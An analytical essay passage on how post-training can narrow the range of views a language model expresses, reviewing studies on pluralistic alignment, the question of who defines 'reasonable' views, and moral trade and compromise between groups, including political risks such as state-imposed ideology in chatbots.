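Training a model towards one set of values can damage its ability to express others. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) gave three models everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. They trained copies of each model to prefer one side. The copies soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to.

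Refusal explained only a small part of this loss. Mostly, the models could no longer tell which answer expressed the opposing view. When the researchers trained them only to recognise the two views, much of the lost ability returned, and the models still preferred the side they had learned to favour. The training was deliberately one-sided, unlike most commercial training, and did not use political doctrines. But the experiment suggests that if a government trained its AI hard enough on an official ideology, the system might be unable to explain the opposition's case, even to the government's own officials. It also suggests that a developer can give a model firm values without destroying its ability to explain opposing views.

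Ordinary training may also reduce variety. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with surveys in several countries and found that base models usually matched the spread of human opinion better than post-trained ones. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 with post-training, where 0 is a perfect match. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more hopeful explanation for similar findings. Base models often produce different views in separate answers, while post-trained models combine them into one longer answer, so post-training may remove less variety than the comparison suggests.

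Developers can make a model present more views if they want to. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even a single small model can be trained to present several perspectives. Dierking and colleagues developed a method that keeps how often each view appears close to a target while improving the model's answers in other ways, but the developer still chooses the target.

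### Who decides what is reasonable?

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions, for example on safety grounds. Somebody has to decide how much support is enough and whose support counts. A model that relied on popular support would leave out any idea too new to have many followers. Today a Chinese company could offer a wide range of views on education or city planning, all within "core socialist values", and describe its model as pluralistic.

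It also matters which population a model's answers are compared with. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other support a proposal, half of the whole population supports it. A model that attributed each group's opinions to the other would still match the national figure perfectly. Their review of 70 works also warns that a model may reproduce a country's dominant norm and overlook the disagreement within it. An authoritarian government could use surveys to justify such a model, since people who are afraid to criticise the government may not tell a pollster what they think.

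Some limit on what an AI will argue for is hard to avoid, because few people want one that argues persuasively for genocide. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that if everyone negotiates the rules, including people whose values fall below a moral minimum, the process may endorse those values. That is a good reason for a minimum standard, but whoever writes the standard gains great power. Present limits already exclude views that many voters hold. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for combining right-wing economics with social liberalism, an outlook that is fairly common in Western parliaments.

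A developer or government could narrow the range of views a model may express in an update, and users might not notice the absence of arguments they had never seen. Independent testers could detect the change by asking the same questions before and after the update. Rival systems would also help, because people could compare their answers and see what one had left out. A pluralistic model from a single supplier serves dissenters better than several rigid national ones as long as the supplier stays tolerant, but it leaves them without an alternative if the supplier becomes less tolerant.

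### Trading between moral views

People with different values might also protect them by making bargains. Toby Ord named this idea in *Moral Trade*, which describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both are pleased with the result.

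Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would all come to share the correct moral view, even with advice from AI far wiser than they are. They think compromise is a more promising route to a good future. Suppose two communities each control 50 regions. The first cares only about ten holy places, of which each side controls five, and the second wants as much land as possible for its people. If the second trades its five holy places for 40 ordinary regions, the first will control all ten holy places and the second will have 85 regions instead of 50. Both get much more of what they value than under the equal split, without either having to convert the other.

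Such gains depend on the two sides wanting different things. If both communities claimed the same holy places for different gods, they would have little to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gains would also be small between groups that each want as many resources as possible for their own purposes, unless some use of those resources satisfied both. This is a problem for many political values because they apply to everyone. A government that believes every person has a right to vote will not be content if only half the world respects that right, though it might still accept a bargain that extended it to a few more countries.

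The parties must also be able to trust each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts enforceable and bargaining easy, which would remove two of the main obstacles. But the ability to make firm commitments would also make threats more effective. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who did care handed over resources. Those people would be worse off whether they gave in or refused, and the most compassionate groups might be the easiest to exploit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, and they are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent this.

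Power also has to remain widely spread. If only a few people hold it, there may be nobody to bargain for the best moral views. A majority could cause the same problem by banning something that only a minority values. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that competing groups may all expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. That holds only while each group has some chance of winning or something the others want, so a power with a decisive advantage would have much less reason to compromise.

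National rivalry could spread power between states in this way, but dissidents inside a state usually control nothing that their government needs. Governments could also make deals that harm dissidents. A democracy might agree to return another country's exiles, or to stop its chatbots from criticising that country's rulers, in exchange for minerals or a military concession. Both governments could think the deal made them better off, even though the exiles had no say in it.
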